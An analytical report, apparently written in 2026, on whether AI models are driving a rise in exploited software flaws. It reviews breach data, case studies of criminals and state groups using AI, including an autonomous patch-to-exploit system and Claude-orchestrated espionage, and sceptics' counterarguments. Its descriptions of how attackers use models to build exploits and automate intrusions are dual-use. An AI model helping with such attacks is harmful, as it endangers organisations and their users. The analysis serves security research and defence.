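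Verizon's data also end in November 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), acknowledges that the data predate the latest models but says that AI has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) argues that the dates rule out AI-assisted research by attackers as the explanation and blames slow patching instead. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers also think patching matters more than AI. The dates rule out the strongest models of 2026 but not the weaker ones that attackers already had, and Verizon found that attackers were using AI for several stages of their work.

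Kutscher is more cautious than Verizon was in its press release. Mandiant says most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, so it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

### Possible causes of the rise

A flaw normally needs an identifier, called a CVE, before anyone can list it as exploited. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to WordPress security firms assigning CVEs to flaws in website add-ons. If attackers were already using those flaws, the count would rise with no increase in attacks. This may explain part of the growth in VulnCheck's count, but Australia's signals intelligence agency warned of a large campaign against content management systems in 2026, so some of the increase is real.

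VulnCheck also issues CVEs itself, but this can't explain the rise, because it issued the identifiers for 9% of the exploited flaws it counted in 2025 and only 7% in early 2026. Wider assignment of CVEs is also a poor explanation for Google's numbers, because it should add mostly low-rated flaws in minor products, while Google's whole increase is among high-risk flaws.

**Better detection** could plausibly explain all of the 10% rise in VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws. VulnCheck began using reports from CrowdSec, a network that pools sightings of attacks, in 2025, and added evidence from its own vulnerable machines that October. In the first half of 2026, CrowdSec was the first to report 64 exploited flaws and VulnCheck the first to report 37. Together these make up a fifth of the total, and they outnumber the whole increase over the previous half-year, which was about 45 flaws. However,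 other organisations would have reported some of these attacks eventually, and both sources were already running in late 2025.

It may also have inflated some longer trends. Rapid7 reports 20-fold growth in exploited flaws of high or critical severity, from seven in 2022 to 146 in 2025. But Google was finding at least 60 or so zero-days in a typical year over that period, so Rapid7 must have missed most of the exploited flaws in 2022. The more recent rise in Rapid7's count, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, is more believable, and it suggests that exploitation was already growing before the strongest models existed.

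Companies have been installing programs that connect language models to their data and tools, and these programs have flaws too. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them published in 2026. Mascellino reports that attackers had exploited only a handful of them, so AI software explains very little of the increase Google reported.

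Flaws in AI products account for more of the rise in VulnCheck's data. It lists 28 exploited flaws in AI products, 21 more than in an average half-year of 2025, while the total number of exploited flaws was about 53 higher. Attackers who exploited one of these products, Langflow, stole passwords and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. AI is partly responsible for these attacks, but only because companies installed AI software. The attackers may not have used AI.

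AI could also increase attacks by helping researchers find and publish more flaws, which would give attackers more to choose from even if their own methods stayed the same. Woollacott reports that the number of high-risk flaws published each month rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes the rise to a wider range of affected makers and to makers publishing many flaws at once.

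A rough calculation suggests that this longer list is only part of the explanation. If the rise was steady, makers published an average of about 240 high-risk flaws a month. If a typical month of 2025 was like January 2026, attackers had 1.8 times as many high-risk flaws to choose from but exploited four times as many, so the share they exploited roughly doubled. January may already have been higher than a typical month of 2025, in which case the share rose less.

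**AI-assisted exploitation.** Attackers may be using a larger share of high-risk flaws because AI helps them build exploits from published patches. The growth in n-days fits this explanation well, and so does its timing, since much of it occurred as capable models became available. Google's researchers say only that "it is possible" attackers find AI useful for this, which is much more cautious than the claim in Greig's headline that AI "fuels exploitation".

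Rapid7 goes further and interprets exploitation becoming the most common attack method in early 2026 as a sign that attackers find it easier with AI than deceiving people. Its evidence is that more than half of the exploited flaws could be attacked over a network without a login or user action. Such flaws attracted attackers long before language models existed, so this doesn't show that attackers used AI. Slow patching could also lead to more n-day attacks, because attackers have more reason to build an exploit when many systems remain unpatched.

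AI has probably contributed to Google's increase by adding to the list of published flaws and by helping some attackers use them. The datasets are too coarse to show how much each effect contributed, or how much of the rise would have happened without AI.

### Data that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers hold the right things constant:

| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
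|---|---|---|
| More flaws with an identifier | Products whose makers issued CVEs consistently in both years | The rise disappears |
| Better detection | Attacks that the same sensors could have seen in both years | The rise disappears |
| AI software as a target | All products except AI software | The rise shrinks |
| More flaws to choose from | Flaws of similar risk in the same products | Attackers exploit a steady share of a larger number |
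| AI-assisted exploitation | Flaws that are hard to exploit and have no public exploit code | Attackers exploit a larger share, or start sooner |

VulnCheck could probably make the first three comparisons with the records it already has. The last comparison is harder, because slow patching or more interest from attackers could produce the same result. Researchers would also need direct evidence of how attackers built their exploits, such as AI companies' records of misuse or files from attackers' machines.

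The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 gave attackers unrestricted use of a model about as capable as Mythos 5. If attackers start exploiting a much larger share of difficult flaws in early 2027, while detection and patching stay about the same, AI would be the most likely reason. If the share hardly changes, a lack of skill probably wasn't holding most attackers back.

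## How are attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws?

Attackers are using AI to study known flaws, write exploits and do much of the routine work of a break-in. Google has obtained an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believes criminals used AI to develop the exploit. It has also found a system that turned published patches into exploits without human direction. But there are few well-documented cases, and they don't show how common such attacks are.

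### How strong is the evidence?

Investigators can learn about attackers' use of AI from files that attackers leave behind, from AI companies' records of what their users did, and from how soon attacks follow a patch. These sources differ a great deal in what they can prove:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own files | What the exploit does, and signs that a model wrote it | How many other attackers do the same |
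| AI companies' records | What attackers asked a model to do | Whether the help made a difference, and what attackers do with other companies' models |
| Timing of attacks | How fast somebody built an exploit | Whether AI had anything to do with it |

Timing is especially weak evidence because attackers were getting faster anyway. In its review of 2025 zero-days, Google noted that Chinese espionage groups had become better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with each other. This had already shortened the time between a flaw's publication and its widespread exploitation.

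### A criminal group's zero-day exploit

The best-known case comes from the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on how attackers use AI. Prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts found that one of their exploits was a script targeting a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw had no patch, and the script was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI.

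The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second check (such as a code from a phone) that follows a password. The attacker still needed a valid username and password, but criminals already trade in stolen passwords, and two-factor authentication exists largely to make those passwords useless. Google told the tool's developers, who have since patched the flaw.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and build the exploit. Most of its evidence comes from how the script is written. The code has detailed help menus, tidy textbook formatting and many explanatory notes like those in programming lessons. It also gives the flaw a CVSS severity score, which a model probably made up, since the flaw was unpublished and had no official score.

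These signs are good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it unaided and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google also points to the type of flaw. The developers had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own rule about the second check. Like the booking flaw, this is a logic flaw, which language models are better at noticing than older tools are, though people find logic flaws too. CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* is more cautious than Google's own report, saying that Google had not yet determined whether AI discovered the flaw.

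It is also unclear how close the criminals came to using the exploit. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably got in the way, although the headline calls the exploit "working". If Google stopped the campaign, AI nearly contributed to a mass attack. But the errors might have spoiled it anyway, in which case the criminals still lacked someone who could check and repair the model's output.

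Google has not named the product or the criminals, or explained how it found the exploit. It hasn't identified the model either, but it is confident that it was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos, so the criminals apparently didn't need Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release a month earlier. Google has good reasons to protect its methods and the product's users, but outsiders can't check its conclusions without the script.

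If nobody ever used the exploit, the flaw doesn't belong in a catalogue of exploited flaws, so one of the clearest signs that criminals use AI on unknown flaws wouldn't count toward the exploitation totals for 2026. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". That is a reasonable guess, since most criminals would not leave such obvious signs in their code, but we can't tell from a single case how many others there are.

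### A system that ran by itself

In September, Google had still not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), however, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

The main example is a system that Google calls exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that analysts found it on a server its operator had left exposed. It used several leading commercial models and others that ran on local machines. Whenever the makers of popular web software published a patch, the system compared the old and new versions, worked out what the patch had probably fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit.

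The same server held data from victims, so the system was more than a prototype. It seems to have mainly targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage of the intrusion.

Someone still had to build the system and give it access to the models. Its settings include a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys for the AI services "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a chatbot's advice, so a model may also have written part of the system. Google describes the operators as Russian-speaking because of the Russian comments, but has not linked them to a particular group or government.

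Otto does not report how many websites the system broke into or what share of its exploits worked. The case is strong evidence that attackers have automated every step from patch to break-in, but it shows little about how well the automation works. A system that fails on 99 of 100 websites could still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing.

Other attackers have automated only parts of their work, often with free tools built for legitimate security testing. Riley reports that one attacker used such a tool, CAIRN, during an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. Another used a modified version of a tool called PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws between late August and early October. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google and its incident responders at Mandiant, calls recent intrusions of this kind "highly-automated".

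Automation can also speed up the rest of an attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used AI agents to take over a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours.

### Why a published patch suits AI

In September, Greig reported that Google's researchers had suggested attackers might get more from AI by using it to study published patches than to look for new flaws. Seven weeks later, Google described Exploit_agent, which was designed to study patches in this way.

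Someone who hunts for an unknown flaw may search a large program and find nothing. If a model does report a flaw, the attacker still has to work out whether it is real. Starting from a patch avoids much of this work, because the maker has already confirmed the flaw and changed the code that contained it. The patch for the clinics' booking system might alter three lines out of 200,000. Riley describes Google's argument as being that an attacker who starts from a patch has a finite amount of material to study.

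Failed attempts are also cheap. In the exploit-building tests from May, GPT-5.5 cost about $260 in computing for each working exploit, including its failures. A real attacker could pay more, because the tests supplied an input that triggered the flaw and a patch does not, but the cost would probably still be far below that of a specialist's time.

The drawback for the attacker is that the patch also protects everyone who installs it. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the booking system. A zero-day would expose all of them, but once a patch is released, 500 install it within three days and another 400 by the end of the month. An attacker who needs a month to build an exploit can reach only the remaining 100. With AI, the same attacker might be ready on day four, when 500 clinics are still open to attack. That is five times as many possible victims, but the clinics that patched within three days are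 no worse off.

If Google is right, much of the extra danger from AI falls on those who are slow to patch. Organisations that update automatically would notice little difference unless exploits started to arrive within hours.

Organisations that are slow to patch may have little time before they are attacked. In late August, attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers and used them as zero-days. Riley reports that after the flaws became public, researchers, including some at the security firm Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. In one, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

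The researchers' exploits show that a model can do this work in a day. It is less certain that the attackers used one. Investigators believe that language models built the exploits used in the campaign, which the security firm GreyNoise tracked. But other attackers had been using the same flaws before the patch came out, so someone could have bought or copied an existing exploit. Attackers also exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days, and there is no public evidence that AI helped them.

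The speed at which exploits appear can also be misleading when nobody checks whether they work. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably generated them. Otto presents this as an example of AI's speed, but it is better evidence that people now publish faulty exploit code faster. Unless someone tests that code first, it could also distort measures like the Zero Day Clock, which stop counting when the first public exploit code appears.

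### State-linked groups

AI companies can see some of what attackers ask their models to do. In May, Google reported that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to find and exploit flaws.

APT45, a North Korean group, used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google believes this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. UNC2814, a group with suspected links to China, told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to look for flaws in internet routers and file-transfer software. Other attackers experimented with a package of more than 85,000 past flaws from a Chinese bug bounty platform, meant to make a model better at analysing code.

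Some attackers had moved beyond research. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents with little human supervision to look for flaws at a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform.

Google's examples show serious and sustained effort, but Google does not credit AI with finding a specific new flaw for any of these groups. APT45 benefited most clearly, and its work was on flaws that were already public. That fits Google's later view of where AI helps attackers most. However, a government that had found a valuable new flaw would try hard to keep it secret.

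### What Anthropic has seen

Anthropic has recorded more cases in which attackers got results. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals and people with political motives. They used Claude to study targets, exploit flaws and steal data, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026).

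In one case, attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work (Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*). Across the hacking cases, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are available to ordinary customers, and not Anthropic's strongest models.

Anthropic argues that AI adds more danger across the attack as a whole than through the exploits it writes, because it lets attackers work faster and reach more targets with fewer people. It thinks too many commentators concentrate on the exploits. Suppose breaking into a clinic takes $5,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic's software has no more flaws than before. This harm would not show up in a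 count of exploited flaws, since the criminal could use the same old flaw against every new victim.

These cases are not a fair sample of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also sees only misuse of its own services, and has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

An earlier Anthropic case raised the same questions about trust. In November 2025 the company disclosed what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It had detected the campaign that September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

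Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work. Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

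Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies normally use to check for the same attackers on their own systems. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that the group had mostly used common open-source tools and had failed against most of its targets. Anthropic later had to correct its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second; the rate was several per second at times.

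The missing traces are the most serious problem, because outsiders could not confirm what happened without them. The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. If a model sends 900 routine requests and a person makes five decisions, the model has done nearly all of the work, but the attack may still depend on the person. Later evidence has weakened Tentler's objection. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in 2026, models completed whole intrusions on simulated networks, and Google has since found exploit_agent on an attacker's server. These findings make Anthropic's account more plausible than it seemed in 2025, but do not verify its details.

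### How often do investigators see AI-assisted exploitation?

Incident responders do not appear to have published the share of their cases in which attackers used AI to exploit a flaw. Hultquist told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is probably true, but "in some capacity" also covers a criminal who only uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fake email.

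Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) concludes, without giving a percentage, that most of the AI-enabled activity seen in the first half of 2026 added to attackers' existing methods instead of replacing them. In malicious software, AI mostly helped with separate tasks, such as writing code or navigating a phone's screen. This agrees with Mandiant's view that ordinary failures still caused most break-ins in 2025. Both assessments cover a period before Google found exploit_agent, so they may understate how much attackers now automate.

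Investigators could easily miss AI's part in an attack. If a criminal exploits the missing check in the booking system, the clinic's records show requests for other patients' appointments, which look the same whether the criminal or a model wrote the script. Recorded Future counted 215 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, and only 66 of them had public exploit code. For the other 149, attackers presumably had to write an exploit or get one privately, and investigators could rarely tell from the victims' records whether AI had helped.

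In both of Google's strongest cases, analysts had the attackers' own code, which most victims never see. One group had left a model's explanations in its script, and the other had left its server exposed. More careful attackers would remove the explanations, and if they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have a record of it. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent skilled attackers.

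Investigators can also wrongly conclude that an attacker used AI, because code that looks as if a model wrote it may have been copied from an exploit that a researcher generated with AI and published.

Fully autonomous attacks may be easier to spot, at least for now. Riley reports that systems like exploit_agent leave a noisy trail because they try many things without human restraint. That should help organisations that monitor their networks, but a small clinic that doesn't would gain little.

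## Why do some specialists think the danger is overstated?

Most sceptics accept that AI finds many real flaws. They doubt that this helps attackers much, because attackers already had plenty of ways in and because a flaw is only the start of an attack. Some also distrust warnings from companies that sell AI. Others point out that cheaper tools can find many of the same flaws, or that the predicted wave of attacks has not come. Few sceptics make all five arguments, and some who make one reject another.

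### Attackers already have enough ways in

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Elze (2026) complained in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that the security industry was forgetting how attackers usually get into organisations. Elze, writing for the security consultancy TrustedSec, considers the model a real advance but thinks ransomware gangs can do without it. Most organisations have several ways in, and the gangs need only one. They buy stolen passwords, deceive employees or use old flaws in equipment that nobody has updated.

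Flaws still matter. They were the most common way in among the breaches in Verizon's latest report, and Elze's own list of everyday methods includes known flaws. But his point is that attackers have never been short of them. If a gang already has more unpatched systems than it has time to attack, finding another thousand flaws won't lead to a matching rise in attacks.

The counterargument is that AI can make more of those flaws worth exploiting. Elze himself writes that the flaws that matter are those attackers can reach "at a cost attackers are willing to pay". An exploit for a program that only a few dozen clinics use may not be worth a specialist's time, but it could be worth building if a model can do it cheaply. ISACA's *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos* similarly argues that falling costs increase the number of capable attackers.

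Elze's history of earlier scares partly supports this reply. Criminals could once cheaply rent exploit kits such as Blackhole and use them to attack web browsers on a large scale. Elze uses this example to show that such periods end, as this one did after the industry got rid of the browser plug-ins that the kits relied on. But criminals in those years still turned to exploits when these became cheap to rent, even though they could also steal passwords and deceive people.

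The argument is most convincing for organisations with weak basic security. A clinic whose staff reuse their passwords is easy to break into with or without AI. A bank that has fixed the easy problems has more to fear from new flaws, because these may be among the few remaining ways in.

### A flaw is only one part of an attack

Recorded Future says an attacker must still confirm that a flaw is real, turn it into a reliable exploit, match it to a target and fit it into an attack that is worth the effort. The company identified only 446 exploited flaws in 2025, while software makers and researchers published nearly 50,000. Elze adds that many flaws are useful only to someone who has already got past an organisation's other defences.

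If the other steps in an attack take most of the effort, making flaws easier to find won't lead to many more attacks. Suppose a break-in takes a criminal 100 hours, including ten to find a usable flaw. A tool that found flaws instantly would save only a tenth of the time.

Criminals' lack of skill may also limit the danger. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (March 2026), a study of online cybercrime communities, found that criminals were using AI to automate routine work and in low-profit schemes such as simple click fraud. Many had taken up "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and AI writes it, but only those who were already skilled did it effectively. The study suggests that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may be indirect, if layoffs push skilled developers into crime.

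However, AI also helps with several other steps. If it finds the flaw and also halves the remaining 90 hours of the criminal's work, the break-in takes 45 hours and the criminal can carry out more than twice as many break-ins. Models have built exploits and completed whole intrusions in tests, and Google has found a system that did both against real websites. The study of criminals came out before most of this evidence. It may also be weak evidence about state groups, which have less reason to discuss their methods with criminals.

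Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts much of the sceptics' reasoning but still expects more harm. Its assessment of the period to 2027 judges it highly likely that AI will increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, similarly states that AI lets attackers "move faster, not necessarily smarter". Greater speed alone may be enough to harm defenders who were already struggling to keep up.

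Some limits on hacking have little to do with computers. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims and launder the money, so a gang that can handle 20 victims a month gains little from access to 200. But this doesn't limit every kind of attack. The criminals who exploited BeyondTrust's software to mine cryptocurrency, for example, didn't have to negotiate with anyone.

### The warnings come from companies with something to sell

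Anthropic sells AI models, including tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and that they themselves need protection. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that many news outlets had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

In *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, Jericho (2026), a blogger with long experience of vulnerability databases, noted that Anthropic's April claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 human reviews. The reviewers chose the same severity level as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Jericho objected that one level is a large difference, and that Anthropic hadn't said which scoring system it used.

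The suspicion about severity was partly justified. Outside firms later checked a larger sample and confirmed that most of the findings were real, but they lowered many of the severity ratings. Anthropic's commercial interest was therefore a good reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them.

Many of the sceptics have something to sell too. VulnCheck and Recorded Future sell information about threats, and TrustedSec sells security advice. Rejecting every claim from an interested party would leave little evidence on either side.

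Some of the warnings also come from bodies that don't sell AI models. On 1 May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposes old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly reports that he expected a "forced correction" across all types of software. But he was describing AI used by "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable" people, which is similar to the sceptics' point about skill.

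In June the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, went further. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Their statement includes no data to support this. They recommended exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, controlling who has access and rehearsing for incidents. Elze, who thinks the hype is wrong, recommends much the same.

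Agencies have an incentive to warn too readily, because people blame them for attacks they failed to foresee but seldom for warnings that come to nothing. Official warnings are also not always independent evidence. Mosk notes that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about Mythos Preview, and that the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Both spoke within about ten days of the announcement, so they probably relied heavily on what Anthropic and the first testers had told them.

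*Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026) reports a talk by Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations. He said the British government was using the latest models to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. Together with the UK AI Security Institute's tests, this is good independent evidence that the models are capable. But any estimate of how much harm attackers would do with them was still a forecast.

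Specialists can distrust the marketing without thinking the danger is small. Jericho mocks the hype at length but concludes that even a 25% rise in published flaws would do organisations as much harm as good, because attackers often use published flaws and defenders already can't keep up with patching. Jericho gives no calculation for the 25% figure.

### Cheaper models find many of the same flaws

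If small, cheap models can find what Mythos Preview found, its release was less of a turning point than Anthropic implied. This is hard to test because the result depends on how much of the search someone has already done for the model. Recognising a mistake in one suspicious function (a short section of a program) is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

Researchers ran at least five such tests between April and July 2026. Three come from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws: Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* and *System Over Model*, and *HoF-Bench* by Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026). Another security company, Semgrep, published *Needles and haystacks* (2026). The fifth, David and Gervais's *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), comes from University College London.

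| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function, with background and sometimes hints | All eight models saw a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system; one of eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD |
| Semgrep | The whole file, without hints | The right function was the main finding in 3 of 80 runs on the same two flaws |
| David and Gervais | The right file, and tools for reading the code | 6 of 54 attempts found the intended flaw |
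| Fort, second test | The whole file, with instructions tuned to memory errors | 13 of 18 runs found the FreeBSD flaw |
| Simecek and colleagues | The right files, searched four times | The best model found 65 of 95 flaws that AISLE's AI had discovered |

The eight-out-of-eight result in the first test received the most publicity but is the weakest evidence. When given the repaired code, the models wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. A perfect score on flawed code means little if the models also report flaws in safe code. Semgrep also argues that AISLE's prompts revealed how the flaws worked. AISLE acknowledges the hints and describes the results as an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

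Semgrep's results show how much this narrowing matters. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, the three flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each recognised the problem in all eight runs. When given the whole file, only GPT-5.4 made it the main finding, in two of eight runs.

In AISLE's second test, however, GPT-5.4 found the same flaw in all three runs when searching the whole file. AISLE's scanner had a model describe the file, searched the file for common memory errors, and then had a model review each finding several times. This supports Fort's claim that the system around a model matters as much as the model, though AISLE had already studied this flaw and knew what its scanner should find. The reviews also reduced false alarms. The six models wrongly reported the flaw in the repaired code in only one of 18 runs.

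David and Gervais have no product to promote, but their test is weaker evidence about current models than it looks. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw. The model they call Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of an Opus 4 version from May 2025, so its single success in 18 attempts is probably not evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do. Each model had only three attempts per flaw, whereas Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD. The public models might have found more with as many attempts.

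Searching unfamiliar code for unknown flaws is a better test, because nobody can supply hints about them. Fort ran a simple AISLE scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. The scan left hundreds of findings, and the team checked the best 30 to 40 with help from stronger AI tools. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one bug, and its security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. All of that weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in computing. But the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL.

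In the larger benchmark by Simecek and colleagues, cheap models did well on web applications but poorly on code in C, the language of most operating systems and encryption libraries. The typical model found 31% of the C flaws, and nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. Combining models helped, and 12 searches split among three cheap ones found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66. All the flaws were public, so the models may have read about some of them in training. The researchers also told the models which files to examine, so the results don't show how well the models would search a whole project.

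Cheap models can therefore find many flaws, but stronger ones still seem to make a substantial difference, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that had other AI tools. However, Anthropic also gave its partners generous computing credits, which may explain part of the increase.

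Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in building exploits. Mosk cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which it scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. OpenAI reported a score higher than 57.2 for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, so the size of the gap is more informative than the exact scores. Fort also accepts that building exploits may depend more on the strongest models, but considers it less important for defenders.

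Fort presents cheap scanning as good news because anyone who maintains software can afford it, but criminals can afford it too. If ordinary models can find serious flaws, restricting Mythos Preview protects people less than Anthropic hoped, and attackers may have had this ability for longer than people assume in public discussion. In July UK AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a downloadable model, matched a leading model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The argument from cheap tools is therefore a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview is unique, but a poor reason to think the danger is small.

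### The predicted wave of attacks has not come

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) argues that attackers have not exploited the flood of new flaws faster than defenders could patch them, despite commentators' warnings that they would. By 27 July, the US vulnerability database had recorded 45,207 new flaws for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

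Garrity's study of the first half of 2026 found that attackers had used AI-found flaws about as rarely as other flaws. He concluded that AI's abilities in this area had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that the impact had been "real but modest".

Garrity makes several concessions, however:

- The risk is not imaginary, and AI-assisted discovery is valuable to attackers as well as defenders.
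- The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation has fallen.
- Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after publication, so it is too early to know whether attacks will grow as fast as the number of flaws.
- Attackers may exploit more flaws as the strongest models become widely available.

He thinks giving defenders the strongest models is more likely to help them secure their software than to help attackers find flaws first, and he does not accept that attackers have the advantage.

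Garrity cited Anthropic's "stalled" public ledger of findings as one sign of hype, but in September he reported that Anthropic had added more findings to it.

Exploitation can go unrecorded for a long time. Jericho points out that VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, listed 4,123 exploited flaws at the start of 2025 and 7,014 by mid-April 2026. Much of the rise came from an effort to record past exploitation that the database had missed, rather than from new attacks. Garrity's data end in June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most attackers had no access to the strongest models during that time.

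Whitehouse predicted a wave of patches, and it arrived. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI for the surge. Attacks grew much less. Google's count of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds in 2026, a serious increase but far smaller than some people feared.

Mosk's November study gives the sceptics some of their best evidence. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview published far more flaws, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but publishing more flaws automatically lowers that share. The unchanged number is more useful because it suggests that publishing the extra flaws gave attackers little help. But the study can't show whether attackers found other flaws with AI and kept them secret.

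People who reject the sceptical case can't easily argue both that cheap models have already spread the ability to find flaws and that restricting the best models prevented a wave of attacks. Both can be true only if something other than finding flaws was holding attackers back. That was most likely the difficulty of building exploits, since the restricted models were clearly better at building them. If so, exploitation should increase in 2027, now that attackers can download a model of roughly Mythos 5's ability.

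### How much of the sceptical case survives?

The first two arguments describe 2026 well. Most attackers had enough ways in without new flaws, and finding flaws was only part of their work. This fits the lack of a sudden wave of attacks, at least in the first half of the year. Many warnings have a commercial interest behind them, which is a good reason to check them, but independent tests have confirmed that the models are capable. Cheap tools do find many of the same flaws, but that is a reason to be more concerned about attackers.

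The surviving arguments support the fairly narrow claim that the number of flaws AI finds is a poor measure of the danger, and that newly discovered flaws were not the main reason organisations got hacked in 2026. They don't show that AI gives attackers little help. Much of the help seen so far has been with known flaws, published patches and the routine work of a break-in, none of which requires finding a new flaw. Elze thinks AI is making old weaknesses more dangerous because organisations now have less time to fix them.

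## How much do limits on access to AI models hold attackers back?

Limits on access probably delay attackers by about five months, which is how long the best downloadable models have recently taken to match restricted ones on security tasks. These limits hold back unskilled attackers more than they hold back governments. Nobody knows how many attacks the delay has prevented, because public data on exploitation are too coarse to show it.

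### What counts as uplift

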